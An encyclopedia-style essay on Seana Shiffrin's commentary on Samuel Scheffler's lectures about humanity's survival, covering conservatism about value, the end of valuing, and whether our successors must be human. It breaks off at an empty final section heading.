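# Seana Shiffrin's "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?" and Samuel Scheffler's Reply

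## Scheffler's 2012 lectures on humanity's survival

"Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?" is the American philosopher Seana Valentine Shiffrin's commentary on two lectures by Samuel Scheffler, also an American philosopher. Scheffler argued in them that much of what people value depends on their confidence that humanity will outlive them. The commentary appeared in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), an Oxford University Press book that also contains the lectures, three other commentaries and Scheffler's reply. Shiffrin accepts much of Scheffler's argument and asks why the end of humanity would dismay people even if it cut nobody's life short. They might mourn the particular things they value, such as their art, institutions and ways of life, or they might be more troubled that nobody would be left to value anything or act on reasons. According to a second-hand account, reading notes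 on the blog ofd-patf (2014), Shiffrin leans towards the second explanation and then asks whether those who carry on valuing have to be human.

The two explanations lead to different hopes for the future. If people are dismayed because valued things would be lost, then a future in which humanity survived but dropped everything we now care about would contain much of what makes extinction frightening. If they are dismayed because valuing would end, that future would be a much smaller misfortune, at least if its people had good reasons for the changes they made.

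### The lectures and the book

Scheffler is a moral and political philosopher who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1977 to 2008 and then moved to New York University. Shiffrin teaches philosophy and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, and has written on promising, freedom of speech and the place of law in moral life. Scheffler gave the lectures at Berkeley in March 2012 as part of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, a series that several universities host. NYU Law (2012) reported the lecture titles as "How People Who Don't Yet Exist Matter More to Us Than People Who Do" and "How the Present Depends on the Future". A seminar with the commentators followed on the third day.

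In the German edition, *Der Tod und das Leben danach*, Scheffler (2015) thanks the commentators at Berkeley, Shiffrin, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, for their public comments. The philosopher Niko Kolodny sent written comments on drafts, then edited the book, introduced it and contributed a fourth commentary. According to the series editors' note in the Polish edition (2019), the two lectures are revised versions of those Scheffler delivered. The book adds a third, on the fear of death and the supposed attractions of immortality, which Scheffler had written for an October 2011 conference in Chicago on the work of Bernard Williams.

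### Two ways for humanity to end

In *The Afterlife*, the published text of the lectures, Scheffler (2012) uses "the collective afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He does not believe that anyone survives death. Most people take the collective afterlife for granted, and the lectures examine what would happen if they could not.

In the first thought experiment, the doomsday scenario, you know that you will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would shrug on the ground that they would not be around to see it, which suggests that people care about things other than their own experiences. Few would weigh the good and bad consequences either, although the end of all love and creativity would also be the end of torture and genocide. Scheffler takes this as a sign that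 people do not care only about whether the best consequences come about. Most people would feel "profound dismay", Scheffler's placeholder for a range of more specific reactions.

In the doomsday scenario, everyone you love who is still alive thirty days after your death dies suddenly, and most of them die too early. That alone would be enough to horrify you, even if the rest of humanity survived, and this horror could obscure your other reactions. So Scheffler turns to a second case, the infertility scenario, which comes from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*. No child has been born for more than twenty-five years, and humanity is dying out as its last generation ages. Everyone can still live a normal life span, so any horror that remains cannot be a reaction to loved ones dying early.

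The second case still involves some particular losses, however. Scheffler notes that many groups and traditions would die out sooner than they otherwise would have, and that people loyal to them would grieve over that. Dismay in the infertile world could therefore still be dismay at the loss of valued things, which leaves room for Shiffrin's question.

### The afterlife conjecture

James imagines a world of lassitude and depression in which even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler's lectures rely only on a weaker claim, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. The conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, no longer see reason to engage in them and become emotionally detached from them.

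The main example is cancer research, which is vulnerable for two reasons. First, a cure may be a long way off, so even the best work today is only a step towards it, and cutting the future short makes it less likely that anyone will find one. Second, a cure is meant to spare many people over a long period, so even immediate success would do little good if humanity were about to disappear. A project with either feature is at risk, and Scheffler finds at least one of them in much science and technology, in political activism, and in efforts to reform institutions or protect the environment.

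An obvious reply is that this is a truism, since nobody keeps pursuing a goal they know to be unattainable. Scheffler agrees, but he is more interested in the fact that the disappearance of everyone else would spoil a project for researchers who willingly work towards cures they do not expect to live to see.

Other activities are harder to judge. Artists and scholars usually have an audience in mind, and that audience would soon be gone. Scheffler also entertains the idea that reading a novel, trying to understand quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal might become less rewarding, because people see such goods as parts of a whole human life and may tacitly see a human life as one link in a chain of generations. He does not insist on this, the most speculative part of his conjecture. He allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever and that friendship would probably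 keep much of its importance.

Scheffler uses the conjecture to compare the infertile world with ours. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. We would regard the infertile world as a catastrophe, though it differs from ours only in that no new people are born. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. Someone might object that the last generation would just be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them, or that the shock would come from disappointed expectations. Scheffler doubts that robot caregivers would calm anyone, and thinks that people who grew up knowing they were the last would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both replies rest on a sense of what is plausible, as Scheffler more or less admits by calling all such reactions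 conjectures.

The comparison is open to doubt even if the conjecture is true. The book's reviewer in Boston Review points out that something can be necessary for us to value things without mattering more to us than those things. Otherwise, the Big Bang would matter more to us than anything. Scheffler had partly anticipated this objection with the example of oxygen. Unlike oxygen, the continuation of human life also matters to people in its own right. They would see its approaching end as a reason why other things mattered less, whereas a lack of oxygen would only cause those things to matter less. This distinguishes humanity's survival from a mere background condition, but it does not show how much people value it compared with the lives of those they love.

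### Valuing and the wish to preserve

The three losses in the conjecture match parts of valuing as Scheffler defines it. To value something is more than to believe it valuable. A person who values a thing normally also

- is open to a range of emotions about it, depending on how it fares
- experiences those emotions as merited
- treats certain facts about it as reasons for action when deciding what to do.

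On this account, a person does not value opera if they sincerely believe it is valuable but never feel or do anything about it. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, Scheffler stresses that this is an account of what it is to value something, and that it leaves open what makes a thing valuable. The account does exclude the view that valuing is just a kind of desire, or just a kind of belief.

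Someone who values a thing in this sense has a stake in its future, because their emotions and reasons will depend on how it fares. Shiffrin looks most closely at Scheffler's claim that there is "a conservative dimension in our attitudes toward what we value", and "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to be sustained or preserved. He uses "conservative" in a sense unrelated to party politics, to mean that people who care about a person, a practice or a place are not indifferent to its destruction and, while they are alive, see reasons to help keep it going. They make wills partly to extend those efforts beyond their deaths.

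In the second lecture, Scheffler claims that to value something is "normally" to see reasons for preserving it or extending it over time. He allows that somebody might genuinely value a thing without caring whether it outlasted the moment, though such cases "must surely be very special". A single counterexample therefore would not refute the claim, though a large class of ordinary ones would damage it. Shiffrin, who calls the claim the conservatism thesis, objects that some valuable things need to end.

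### Traditions and a place in the future

Death ends a person's ability to help preserve what they value. Traditions partly solve this problem. Scheffler describes them as practices that people organise to preserve what they value beyond the life span of any one person or generation. A tradition usually has far more resources for this than an individual does. By taking part, a person adds their effort to a much larger one and can think of themselves as a custodian of values that will later belong to others.

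Traditions also help with a second problem: the future after one's death can look like a blank. It looks less blank to people whose friends and family will outlive them. Scheffler says such people have a personalized relation to the future, in which the world after their death appears as a social world where they still have a place, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. They can take comfort in this without believing that they will survive, as long as they can think that they would be at home if they did. Nations and communities can serve the same purpose for people who will not be remembered individually. Shared values usually hold such groups together, so the effort to preserve values and the effort to keep a place in the future tend to merge.

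Doomsday and infertility defeat both efforts. But Scheffler thinks attachment to particular people and traditions explains only part of the reaction. A cancer researcher's work would also lose its point, although it does not depend on any such loyalty. Scheffler therefore argues more broadly that individuals value things against a background assumption that human life matters and has a history longer than any one person's. This holds even for people with solitary tastes. In Scheffler's words, "Humanity itself as an ongoing historical project" supplies the frame of reference for most judgments about what matters. Without it, the idea that things matter would lose its secure place in our thinking.

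This last claim goes beyond conservatism about value, which concerns a person's wish that the things they value should last. Here the threat is to valuing itself. Scheffler holds both views, and he does not settle in the lectures how much of the dismay each explains. The Boston Review critic adds that a human future consisting of Mafia-like families fighting on a galactic scale, or of nothing but reality shows, might demoralise us too. If so, survival is not enough, and the future has to contain lives in which people value things and pursue them. The critic is unsure whether Scheffler would accept this stronger claim.

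### What people would feel and what they should feel

So far the argument has mostly concerned how people would react. Whether they would be right is a separate matter, and Scheffler distinguishes three claims about how what matters depends on the collective afterlife:

| Claim | What it states |
|---|---|
| Attitudinal dependence | Things matter to us only as long as we are confident that others will live on |
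| Evaluative dependence | Things are valuable only if others will in fact live on |
| Justificatory dependence | We have good reason to attach importance to things only if others will in fact live on |

None of the three claims covers everything, since Scheffler makes exceptions for such things as relief from pain. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. To connect it with the other two, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers people in a doomed world a choice between restoring humanity's future and taking a drug that makes everyone falsely believe it has one. Either would make their activities matter to them again, but they would not regard the two as equally good, because after taking the drug they would be mistaken to attach importance to what they did. This suggests that people tacitly accept all three claims, though Scheffler admits it does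 not show that the evaluative and justificatory claims are true. He thinks it implausible that cancer research would keep its value in a doomed world, but in the lectures he leaves the question open for scholarship. A historian who lost heart over a study of Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or might be discovering that the value of the work had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

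Wolf challenges this point. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she grants that the approaching end of humanity would unsettle people at first, but sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another, and should still have the motivation to do so.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, the philosopher Travis Timmerman gives an example on the same side. An artist, Alice, is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, no one will photograph it, and she expects it to have no influence on later art. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to consider it less worth making. He concedes that reasonable people may have different intuitions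 about this. The example also doesn't extend to cancer research, whose benefits lie almost entirely in the future that infertility would remove.

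## Shiffrin on what doomsday would destroy, and Scheffler's reply

Timmerman's ice sculpture also raises a problem for conservatism about value, Scheffler's claim that valuing a thing normally involves wanting it to be sustained or preserved. Visitors to the exhibition can love the sculpture and be content that it will melt by dawn. Shiffrin's commentary relies on cases like this. If people often value things they do not want to preserve, the wish to preserve valued things may not be why the end of humanity is so dismaying.

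The steps of the argument come second-hand from the ofd-patf notes, which give page references but few of Shiffrin's examples. Examples without a named source are illustrations, not Shiffrin's.

### Where Shiffrin agrees with Scheffler

Shiffrin generally accepts the afterlife conjecture. She agrees that people value more than their own experiences, and that they are less egoistic than they suppose, because they understand themselves in deeply social terms.

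One objection to the claim about experiences is that our distress at the thought of the asteroid is itself an experience, so perhaps we only want to be spared that distress. Scheffler replies in the first lecture that the distress has to be about something, and that we would have nothing to be distressed about if the destruction of the earth did not matter to us. He adds that this supports what Robert Nozick concluded from the "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give people any experiences they liked and that Nozick thought most of us would refuse.

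On egoism, Scheffler claims only that there is "a very specific sense" in which humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Two other commentators are more doubtful than Shiffrin. Frankfurt questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies and, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that we may have it simply because of natural selection. Kolodny raises the possibility that the concern is ultimately egoistic. Shiffrin grants that people care about what happens after they die, but disagrees with Scheffler about what exactly they care about.

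### Valuable things that should end

Scheffler uses grief to explain how conservatism leads to dismay at doomsday. While we are alive, we grieve when people we love die suddenly or when something we value deeply is destroyed. He thinks we are bound to react in a similar way to the prospect of losing everything we treasure at once, including institutions, practices and ways of life as well as physical objects. On this account, the dismay is a familiar kind of grief on an enormous scale.

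Shiffrin suggests that the dismay is about something more general, the loss of the human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing". She begins her case by doubting the conservatism thesis, at least in its simple form.

One doubt is that some valuable things need to end. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, reports Shiffrin's suggestion that prolonging a conversation or a musical performance indefinitely would destroy it or make it less valuable. For a listener who loves a symphony, wanting it to end at the right moment is part of caring about it.

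Shiffrin also counts our own lives among the things that need to end. Scheffler can hardly object to this example, since he argues in the book's third lecture that we cannot think of something as a life unless it has limits in time. On his view, love, work, creativity and the other things we cherish most are values for us because of their role in lives that end. He still thinks it is reasonable to fear death. These views are compatible if a person can want more life without wanting endless life. Kolodny similarly says in his commentary that people can keep wishing to live a little longer even if immortality would be worthless.

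This suggests a milder form of conservatism, on which people who value a thing want it not to end too soon. But it needs a standard for "too soon", and how long a thing has lasted does not provide one. A conversation may be complete after ten minutes, and a language that dies after a thousand years may still have died too early. We have to ask whether the thing had run its course or there was a good reason for it to stop.

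Shiffrin next suggests that conserving a value need not be a matter of time at all. The notes don't explain this, but a concert offers one way to understand it. Someone who plays a concert well and protects it from interruption has done what its value calls for without making it any longer. Erich Matthes defends a view that fits this reading in *Engaging with the Past* (2013), a dissertation on the value of historical things. He argues that value fundamentally gives us reasons to engage with things in ways that suit them, such as looking at a painting, playing a sport or savouring a fine meal, and that reasons to preserve things depend on these reasons to engage. In the case of the meal, people respond to its value by eating it, which uses it up.

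The same thought applies to Scheffler's own definition of valuing. It requires a person to see reasons for action, but these need not be reasons to preserve the thing valued, so the link with preservation is a further claim. Someone could fully meet the definition in valuing a meal or a conversation without wanting it to last.

Values can also change. Suppose that villagers who love the local hunt watch their grandchildren give it up out of concern for the animals. The villagers may find this painful and never stop missing the hunt. But they can see that their grandchildren are considering what matters and living accordingly, as they themselves once did. Shiffrin accepts that it can be hard to see old values give way to new ones, but she denies that this loss is dispiriting in the way doomsday is.

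### The end of valuing and loss without good reason

Shiffrin proposes that doomsday is different because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". "Reason" here means something that would justify the loss. An astronomer could explain an asteroid strike, but nothing about opera or friendship would justify their ending when the asteroid arrives. The grandchildren, by contrast, have a reason to give up the hunt.

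Shiffrin therefore has two explanations of the dismay. People may be dismayed because nobody will value anything or act on reasons any more, or because valuable things will be lost without good reason. These explanations fit together well, because giving up an old value for a good reason is part of the practice of valuing and does not threaten it. A catastrophe leaves no one to think about what to keep, and it destroys things whose fate people ought to have decided by thinking about them.

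The explanations are still distinct. Losses without good reason happen all the time, as when a careless builder knocks down a fine house, and valuing goes on. Valuing could also, in principle, end for a good reason.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases, not taken from Shiffrin or Scheffler, help distinguish these explanations from each other and from simple conservatism. In each, everyone alive today lives out a normal life.

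| Case | Dismay at the loss of valued things | Dismay at the end of valuing | Dismay at loss without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks survive with no one to value them | Somewhat reduced, since the artworks last | As great as at doomsday | Slightly reduced, since almost everything else still ends for no reason |
| People survive but give up our values for good reasons | Nearly as great as at doomsday | Little or none | Little or none |
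| People survive but lose our values through neglect or force | Nearly as great as at doomsday | Little or none | Severe |
| Nothing survives | Full | Full | Full |

In the case of the surviving artworks, humanity has died out through infertility, but machines keep every museum in perfect order for a million years. If we mainly wanted valued things to last, this should comfort us somewhat, but many people would probably find very little comfort in it. Matthes would agree with them, since he holds that there is no reason to preserve even the Mona Lisa if nobody can ever engage with it. Nebel leans the other way and thinks we would have reason to prevent the destruction of great art even if nobody appreciated its value.

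Scheffler has an answer to this case that does not depend on who is right about the Mona Lisa. He thinks people want to preserve practices, among other things, and looking at paintings is a practice. The museums would not preserve that practice, even though they would save the canvases, so a conservative about value can also expect us to find the museums a poor consolation. The case counts only against a conservatism restricted to objects.

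Reasoned change is a harder case for him. In five hundred years, people might no longer write novels, play any music we would recognise or keep up any of our institutions, having considered each of these and turned to something else for good reasons. Simple conservatism implies that we should be nearly as dismayed by this as by doomsday, because nearly everything we treasure would be gone. That seems wrong, because although we might feel sad or left behind, we would not think this a catastrophe.

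A conservative could say that our descendants' good reasons would persuade us too if we knew them. Valuing a thing includes believing it valuable, so if we came to see that novels were worthless, we would stop valuing them and stop wanting them to survive. This reply works if our descendants have discovered a mistake. But people can have good reasons to give up something still valuable, since no one has time for every worthwhile pursuit. Our descendants might admire the novel but prefer to spend their lives on other things. We would then have no reason to stop valuing novels, and conservatism would still predict more dismay than most of us would probably feel.

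The values could instead disappear because a later regime bans the music and burns the books, or because people grow careless and forget how to read the scores. People would then go on to value other things. Exactly the same things could be lost as under reasoned change, so simple conservatism predicts the same reaction to both. Most people would surely think the burning worse, because the values would be lost "for no reason or for bad reasons."

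This case also separates Shiffrin's two explanations. Valuing continues during and after the regime, so what we feel when we picture the fires cannot be dismay at the end of valuing. One could reply that censorship damages the practice of acting on reasons, because it stops people from deciding for themselves what to keep. That reply is plausible when valuable things are lost through force, but less so when they are simply forgotten and no one has been prevented from thinking.

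All the explanations predict dismay if nothing survives, so the doomsday and infertility scenarios cannot decide between them. A better test is a variation in which the last generation learns that any child born from then on would live in constant agony, and chooses for that reason to have no children. Humanity would then end for a good reason. If this would dismay us much less than ordinary infertility, the lack of a good reason must explain much of our dismay at infertility. If it would dismay us almost as much, the end of valuing matters to us whatever causes it. The second answer seems a little more likely, because we could approve of the decision and still find it terrible that anyone had to make it.

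Neither of Shiffrin's explanations is enough alone. The end of valuing does not explain why burning the books seems worse than outgrowing them, and the lack of a good reason for the loss does not fully explain why even a justified extinction would be so bleak. Together, the two explanations cover the cases better than simple conservatism does.

It is unclear how much these reactions show. Peter Stone, who reviewed the book for Metapsychology, sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about a world without a collective afterlife, since nobody has ever lived in one. Berel Dov Lerner, in Philosophy in Review, notes that Scheffler cites no psychological research. These complaints apply fully to the cases of the surviving museums and extinction by choice. They apply less to the other two cases, because people have often seen customs die out after argument or be stamped out. Those two cases are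 the closest to ordinary experience, and the contrast between them causes the most trouble for simple conservatism.

### What Scheffler can say in reply

Stone reports that Scheffler opens his reply to the commentators by modestly describing the lectures as "exploratory and speculative". Neither Stone nor Lerner reports what he says there about conservatism, but Lerner quotes the reply on two related points.

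Scheffler concedes that matters might be different if we thought that future people and their values would be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". Lerner takes this to mean that humanity's survival might not sustain our values unless future people were at least minimally similar to us in culture. This reading goes further than Scheffler's words, because people can differ from us in almost everything without being depraved. The descendants who gave up novels for good reasons are an example. The concession fits Shiffrin's view quite well, since it makes the quality of future people's values matter without requiring those values to be ours.

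The other point is what the commentators call the Alvy Singer problem, after the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day end. The problem is to explain why an end in the next century should be so devastating if it would be absurd to lose heart over one billions of years away. Scheffler writes that he does "not claim to have a solution". Shiffrin's explanations don't solve it either, because the end of the universe would also end valuing, and for no good reason. By then people might have brought many particular things to a fitting close, but this would not make the end of valuing itself any more fitting.

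Scheffler could defend his claim about conservatism by pointing to several qualifications in his lectures. He introduces the claim with "in general" and stops just short of asserting a conceptual connection. He also warns that when he writes of what "we" feel, he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, however many that is. This last qualification does not help much against Shiffrin, because her examples concern what the same person wants for different things, and someone can want a library to last and a conversation to end.

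The other qualifications do help, because a claim about what valuing normally involves can allow for a few things that ought to end. Scheffler could add that people who want a performance to finish usually want music to go on, so they still want to preserve the practice. Much of what he lists as valued consists of practices. But he also claims a close connection between valuing a thing and seeing reasons to preserve it oneself, and conversations, meals and concerts are too ordinary to be rare exceptions. Some practices should end too. Members of a protest movement may love it for its own sake and still look forward to the day when nobody needs it.

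Scheffler's wording leaves room for most of Shiffrin's counterexamples, but accommodating them limits what he can explain with it. Suppose he says that people want valued things to last for as long as is fitting, and that they can accept a change made for good reasons. This is believable, and Shiffrin would object to little of it. On this view, though, doomsday would dismay us because it ends things unfittingly and for no good reason, which is Shiffrin's explanation.

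Scheffler may not mind, since conservatism was only part of his explanation. He wrote that "many" of our reactions to doomsday have to do with the loss of particular people and things, and he argued separately that the idea of anything mattering depends on humanity's having a future. Although this second argument resembles Shiffrin's concern for valuing, it is about people alive now, whose confidence in their values would weaken if they knew humanity was about to end, while Shiffrin is concerned with what would be missing afterwards. Her explanation could therefore be correct even if Wolf is right that people in a doomed world should overcome their loss of confidence. They might go back to their music and friendships with as much conviction as before, and still be appalled that no one would care about anything after they were gone.

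## Whether those who come after us must be human

If people dread the end of valuing, as Shiffrin suggests, it is not obvious why humans must be the ones to continue it. Another species might do so after we die out. Scheffler considers this possibility in a long footnote at the end of his first lecture, and Shiffrin explores it in the second half of her commentary.

### Scheffler's footnote

In the main text of the lectures, Scheffler treats the survival of human beings and of persons as the same thing. In the footnote he separates them, because many philosophers think that members of a nonhuman species could in principle be persons, able to reason and value as we do. He asks us to suppose that human beings are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman person will suddenly emerge on earth. If knowing this would restore our confidence in the value of our activities, perhaps we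 care about persons, and if not, perhaps about human beings in particular. Or perhaps we care about neither, and want there to be people who share our values and try to continue our traditions.

The table shows which successors would satisfy each of these concerns.

| Who comes after us | If we care about human beings | If we care about persons | If we care about people who share our values |
|---|---|---|---|
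| Humans with our values | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Humans without our values | Enough | Enough | Not enough |
| Nonhuman persons with our values | Not enough | Enough | Enough |
| Nonhuman persons without our values | Not enough | Enough | Not enough |

Scheffler thinks most of us want later generations to hold the values we care about most, but that humanity's survival also matters to us apart from those values. We want humanity to continue even though we know its values will change in ways we cannot foresee and would not always welcome. He thinks nonhuman persons might offer "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that their arrival would seem "just as good as the survival of our own" species. He adds that these are empirical questions about very unusual circumstances and are extremely hard to answer.

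"Humans without our values" covers very different futures. Descendants who had outgrown our values for good reasons would still lead lives full of things they cared about. The Boston Review critic imagines a much worse future, in which human beings survive as "fully pacified fodder for the hungry aliens", and thinks this might demoralise us as extinction would. Our species would still exist in that future, and so would beings who value things, if the aliens value anything, but it seems that neither fact alone would reassure us.

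Scheffler also shifts the question slightly during the footnote, from whether a new species would restore our confidence in what we do to whether it would be as good as human survival, which he doubts. People might regain much of their confidence and still wish that their successors were human. New techniques for making buildings safe in earthquakes, one of his examples of a threatened project, would protect any species that lived in buildings. A novelist could hope for readers if the newcomers could make sense of novels. A cure for cancer would help them only if their bodies were enough like ours, and work for the survival of a particular nation would still come to nothing.

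In the footnote, Scheffler gives only one reason for this preference, and he calls it part of the explanation. He doubts that nonhuman persons would give us a personalized relation to the future, the sense of still having a place in the social world after we die. That is plausible for the species he describes, since it appears suddenly and has never had anything to do with us, but the suddenness may matter more than the biology. Suppose that nonhuman persons had lived among us for two centuries as neighbours, colleagues and friends, while a human colony on a distant planet had never heard of us. Some of the nonhumans would remember us, and we could easily imagine rejoining their company. If Scheffler's reason is the only one, they should comfort us more than the colonists, and anyone who still preferred the colonists would need a different reason.

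His reason also fits awkwardly with the main claim of the lectures. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies highlights Scheffler's point that future beings can give value to our lives without being closely related to us. A cancer researcher, for example, works for patients she will never meet. Scheffler writes that the wish for a personalized relation to the future, by contrast, "seems to require particularistic satisfaction", meaning that particular people, groups or traditions must survive. He could reply that humanity is the largest group we belong to, and that it can make us feel at home in the future much as a nation can. This view would count a human stranger five thousand years from now as one of us, but not a nonhuman friend next door. Some people may feel that way, but Scheffler does not argue in the footnote that they should.

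### A species that appreciates what we valued

Shiffrin approaches the question through what she calls our "interest in being a part of human history". According to the ofd-patf notes, the source for her argument here, she considers whether this might really be an interest in being part of a history of rational value, which need not be human. She imagines that human beings die out and are followed by another species that is rational, has values, and appreciates "what we valued and why". She finds this prospect less troubling than doomsday.

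Someone can appreciate a value without sharing it. People who share our love of opera value it themselves, in Scheffler's full sense, while people who only appreciate that love understand what we saw in opera and can recognise our reasons as reasons, though they may never go. A historian can understand why medieval monks prized silence, and even find it admirable, without wanting to live in a monastery. But appreciation requires knowing why people valued something, not just that they did. An archivist who knew only that humans used to gather in large halls to hear one another sing would not yet appreciate our love of opera.

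The beings Shiffrin imagines therefore fall between Scheffler's nonhuman persons who share our values and those who don't. Frankfurt's commentary allows for a similar middle position when he suggests that we care about future humans who share our values or at least appreciate the work we have done for them.

Shiffrin's argument cannot require our successors to share our values, because requiring them to value exactly what we value would commit her to the simple conservatism she rejects. Whether they must appreciate our values depends on which of her two explanations of our dismay at doomsday we consider. If we are dismayed because valuing would stop, any species that valued things and acted on reasons would help, even if its members had never heard of us. Such a species would help much less if we are dismayed because valuable things would vanish for no good reason.

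If rational beings evolved on earth ten million years after us and never found a trace of our existence, valuing would have resumed, but everything we cared about would still have disappeared without anyone's considering whether to keep it. Most of us would probably take only slight comfort in this. Beings who appreciated our values could keep some of our practices and give up others after thinking about them, as our own descendants would otherwise have done. Appreciation makes this possible because nobody can reject a practice for a good reason without understanding what there was to be said for it.

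This may be why Shiffrin includes appreciation in her example, though she need not mean it as a requirement. Her claim is comparative, and a species that knew nothing about us might also be better than nothing.

### No valuers before us and none after us

Shiffrin next compares the future with the past. We are not troubled that nobody valued anything before human beings existed, but we find it awful to think that nobody will value anything after us.

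The comparison recalls an old argument about individual death. The Roman poet Lucretius held that the time after our death should not trouble us, since the time before our birth does not. In his own commentary (also summarised in the ofd-patf notes), Kolodny thinks the principle behind this argument has a strange consequence. If we should not fear a future that resembles a past we do not mind, then it seems we should not fear bad futures that are relevantly like bad pasts either. A patient facing a second painful operation would hardly accept that. So the likeness between the absence before us and the absence after us does not prove that we should feel the same about both.

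The asymmetry does count against the idea that we are dismayed simply because we want the universe to contain as much valuing as possible. If that were the reason, a billion empty years in the past would be as regrettable as a billion in the future. Rejecting this idea fits Scheffler's observation that few people would respond to doomsday by adding up its good and bad consequences.

Our calm about the time before there were valuers is better explained by the fact that nothing ended then than by our inability to change the past. The last generation in an infertile world cannot change the future either, and that does not make them calm. Before there were valuers, no one's project failed, and nothing that anyone cared about was lost. This fits well with Shiffrin's idea that we object to losing valuable things for no good reason, because such a loss can happen only once someone values something.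 It also fits her other explanation, as long as the trouble is that valuing ends and not that there are times without it.

Another possible explanation is that we are calm about the empty past because we never believed anyone was there. An example of Shiffrin's helps to test this. Suppose we discovered that aliens had created us very recently and left false evidence of a long human past. We would then lose something we thought we had, as people do when they learn that humanity has no future.

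The losses would be considerable. There would have been no ancient Athens, and none of our supposed ancestors would have lived. Scheffler mentions in a note that taking part in a tradition lets people feel they have inherited values from those who came before them, and for most traditions that feeling would be mistaken. His historian of Bulgarian military history would be especially badly off, because the wars the historian studied would never have taken place. The cancer researcher could continue working, because the patients would be real and a cure would help just as many of them, whereas infertility threatens the cancer research more than the historical research.

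Shiffrin infers that it would be unsettling to learn that humanity had no rich history, but not nearly as bad as learning that it had no future. This limits what our interest in belonging to human history can explain. Scheffler places each human life in a chain of generations that extends into both the past and the future. If we cared equally about both, discovering that almost all of the past was a forgery should upset us about as much as universal infertility would. If Shiffrin is right about our reaction, we care far more about the future.

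Shiffrin does not conclude that the past is unimportant to us, which would be hard to argue because the discovery would unsettle us. Some of the shock would come from having been fooled, but some would surely come from losing the ancestors themselves. Scheffler could accept her comparison without giving up much. His afterlife conjecture is about the future, and a humanity that began last year could still be an "ongoing" historical project if it had a long future. The example raises more difficulty for his broader suggestion that we value things against the background of a history longer than any one person's life. People who learned the truth about the aliens would lack such a history and could only expect one in the future.

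The people in the example are human and expect to have human descendants, so it does not directly test whether the future has to be human, but we can extend it to bear on that question. If the forged past includes plays and symphonies, the aliens presumably created them, so we have inherited the art of another species. Many of us would go on performing it, and we might eventually become curious about the aliens who made it. We would then stand to the aliens roughly as Shiffrin's successor species would stand to us. If we could find good reasons to care about the aliens' symphonies, another species could find good reasons to care about ours.

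### Belonging and valuing

Scheffler and Shiffrin contradict each other less than they seem to, because they compare the successor species with different things. Scheffler doubts that it would be as good as human survival, while Shiffrin finds it less troubling than doomsday. Both are right if its arrival would be worse than human survival but better than doomsday, and Scheffler already places it there when he writes of "some consolation."

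Scheffler moves a little closer to Shiffrin in his reply to the commentators. He concedes that matters might be different if "our human successors" had thoroughly depraved values, so human survival may not be enough to sustain our confidence. This does not imply that admirable nonhumans would do just as well, and it does not change his preference for human beings.

Shiffrin and Scheffler could still disagree about how much consolation nonhuman successors would provide, because they disagree about what matters. Scheffler prefers humans because people want to belong in the world that comes after them. Neither of Shiffrin's explanations requires us to belong. Their views would differ if we had to choose between two nonhuman species that were equally rational and equally able to appreciate our values, one that had lived beside us for generations and one about to arrive from elsewhere. Shiffrin's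 explanations give us no reason to prefer either. Many people would probably prefer the familiar species, which suggests that Scheffler is right that belonging matters, though not that being human does, since neither species is human.

Some people will feel that it matters whether our successors are human, and will not think they need to argue for it. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers them some support. He reads Scheffler as holding that our lives have meaning largely because we contribute to the well-being of later human beings, and he proposes attachment to humanity's future as a better ground for caring about it. If we mainly want to contribute, it should not matter much which species benefits. But another species' success would not make up for the loss of humanity if we are attached to humanity itself, just as a neighbour's thriving children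 would not make up for the loss of one's own.

Scheffler would probably not ask for a further justification of such an attachment. He finds it implausible that human existence has so much impersonal value that any future with humans is better than every future without them, so his preference does not rest on a claim that our species is superior. He says the basis for criticising people who take comfort in being survived by those they love is "obscure" if they make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief. He adds that an evolutionary explanation of a desire would not show that the desire was not genuine. The same defence can cover attachment to a species, though an evolutionary explanation would not show that the attachment was justified.

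This defence works for grief, since people who mourn a dying language need not believe that it was better than other languages. It is harder to defend choices that affect others in this way, and the Boston Review critic describes one involving an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. If the tribe dies now, the other half will restore the population within about four generations, and humanity will continue for another three. The alternative is to save the tribe's present members and let humanity end a few generations after they are gone. The critic does not know which he would choose, but knows of "tribalists" who would find the loss of the tribe more demoralising than the end of humankind.

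A nonhuman person might see someone who cares only about human survival as a tribalist. That person would have little to complain about if the last human beings merely mourned their species. But if they used up the planet because they thought no other kind of life counted, those who had to live there afterwards could reasonably demand a better justification than humans' attachment to their own species.

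## Later work on preservation and non-human successors, 2014 to 2026

Since *Death and the Afterlife*, philosophers have returned to both of Shiffrin's questions, though mostly while discussing Scheffler. Nebel cites Shiffrin's suggestion about conversations and performances, but finds that it doesn't fully explain why some valuable things should end. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) challenges conservatism on other grounds and mentions Shiffrin only in a footnote about Scheffler's reply.

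### Hoping for humanity's survival without conservatism

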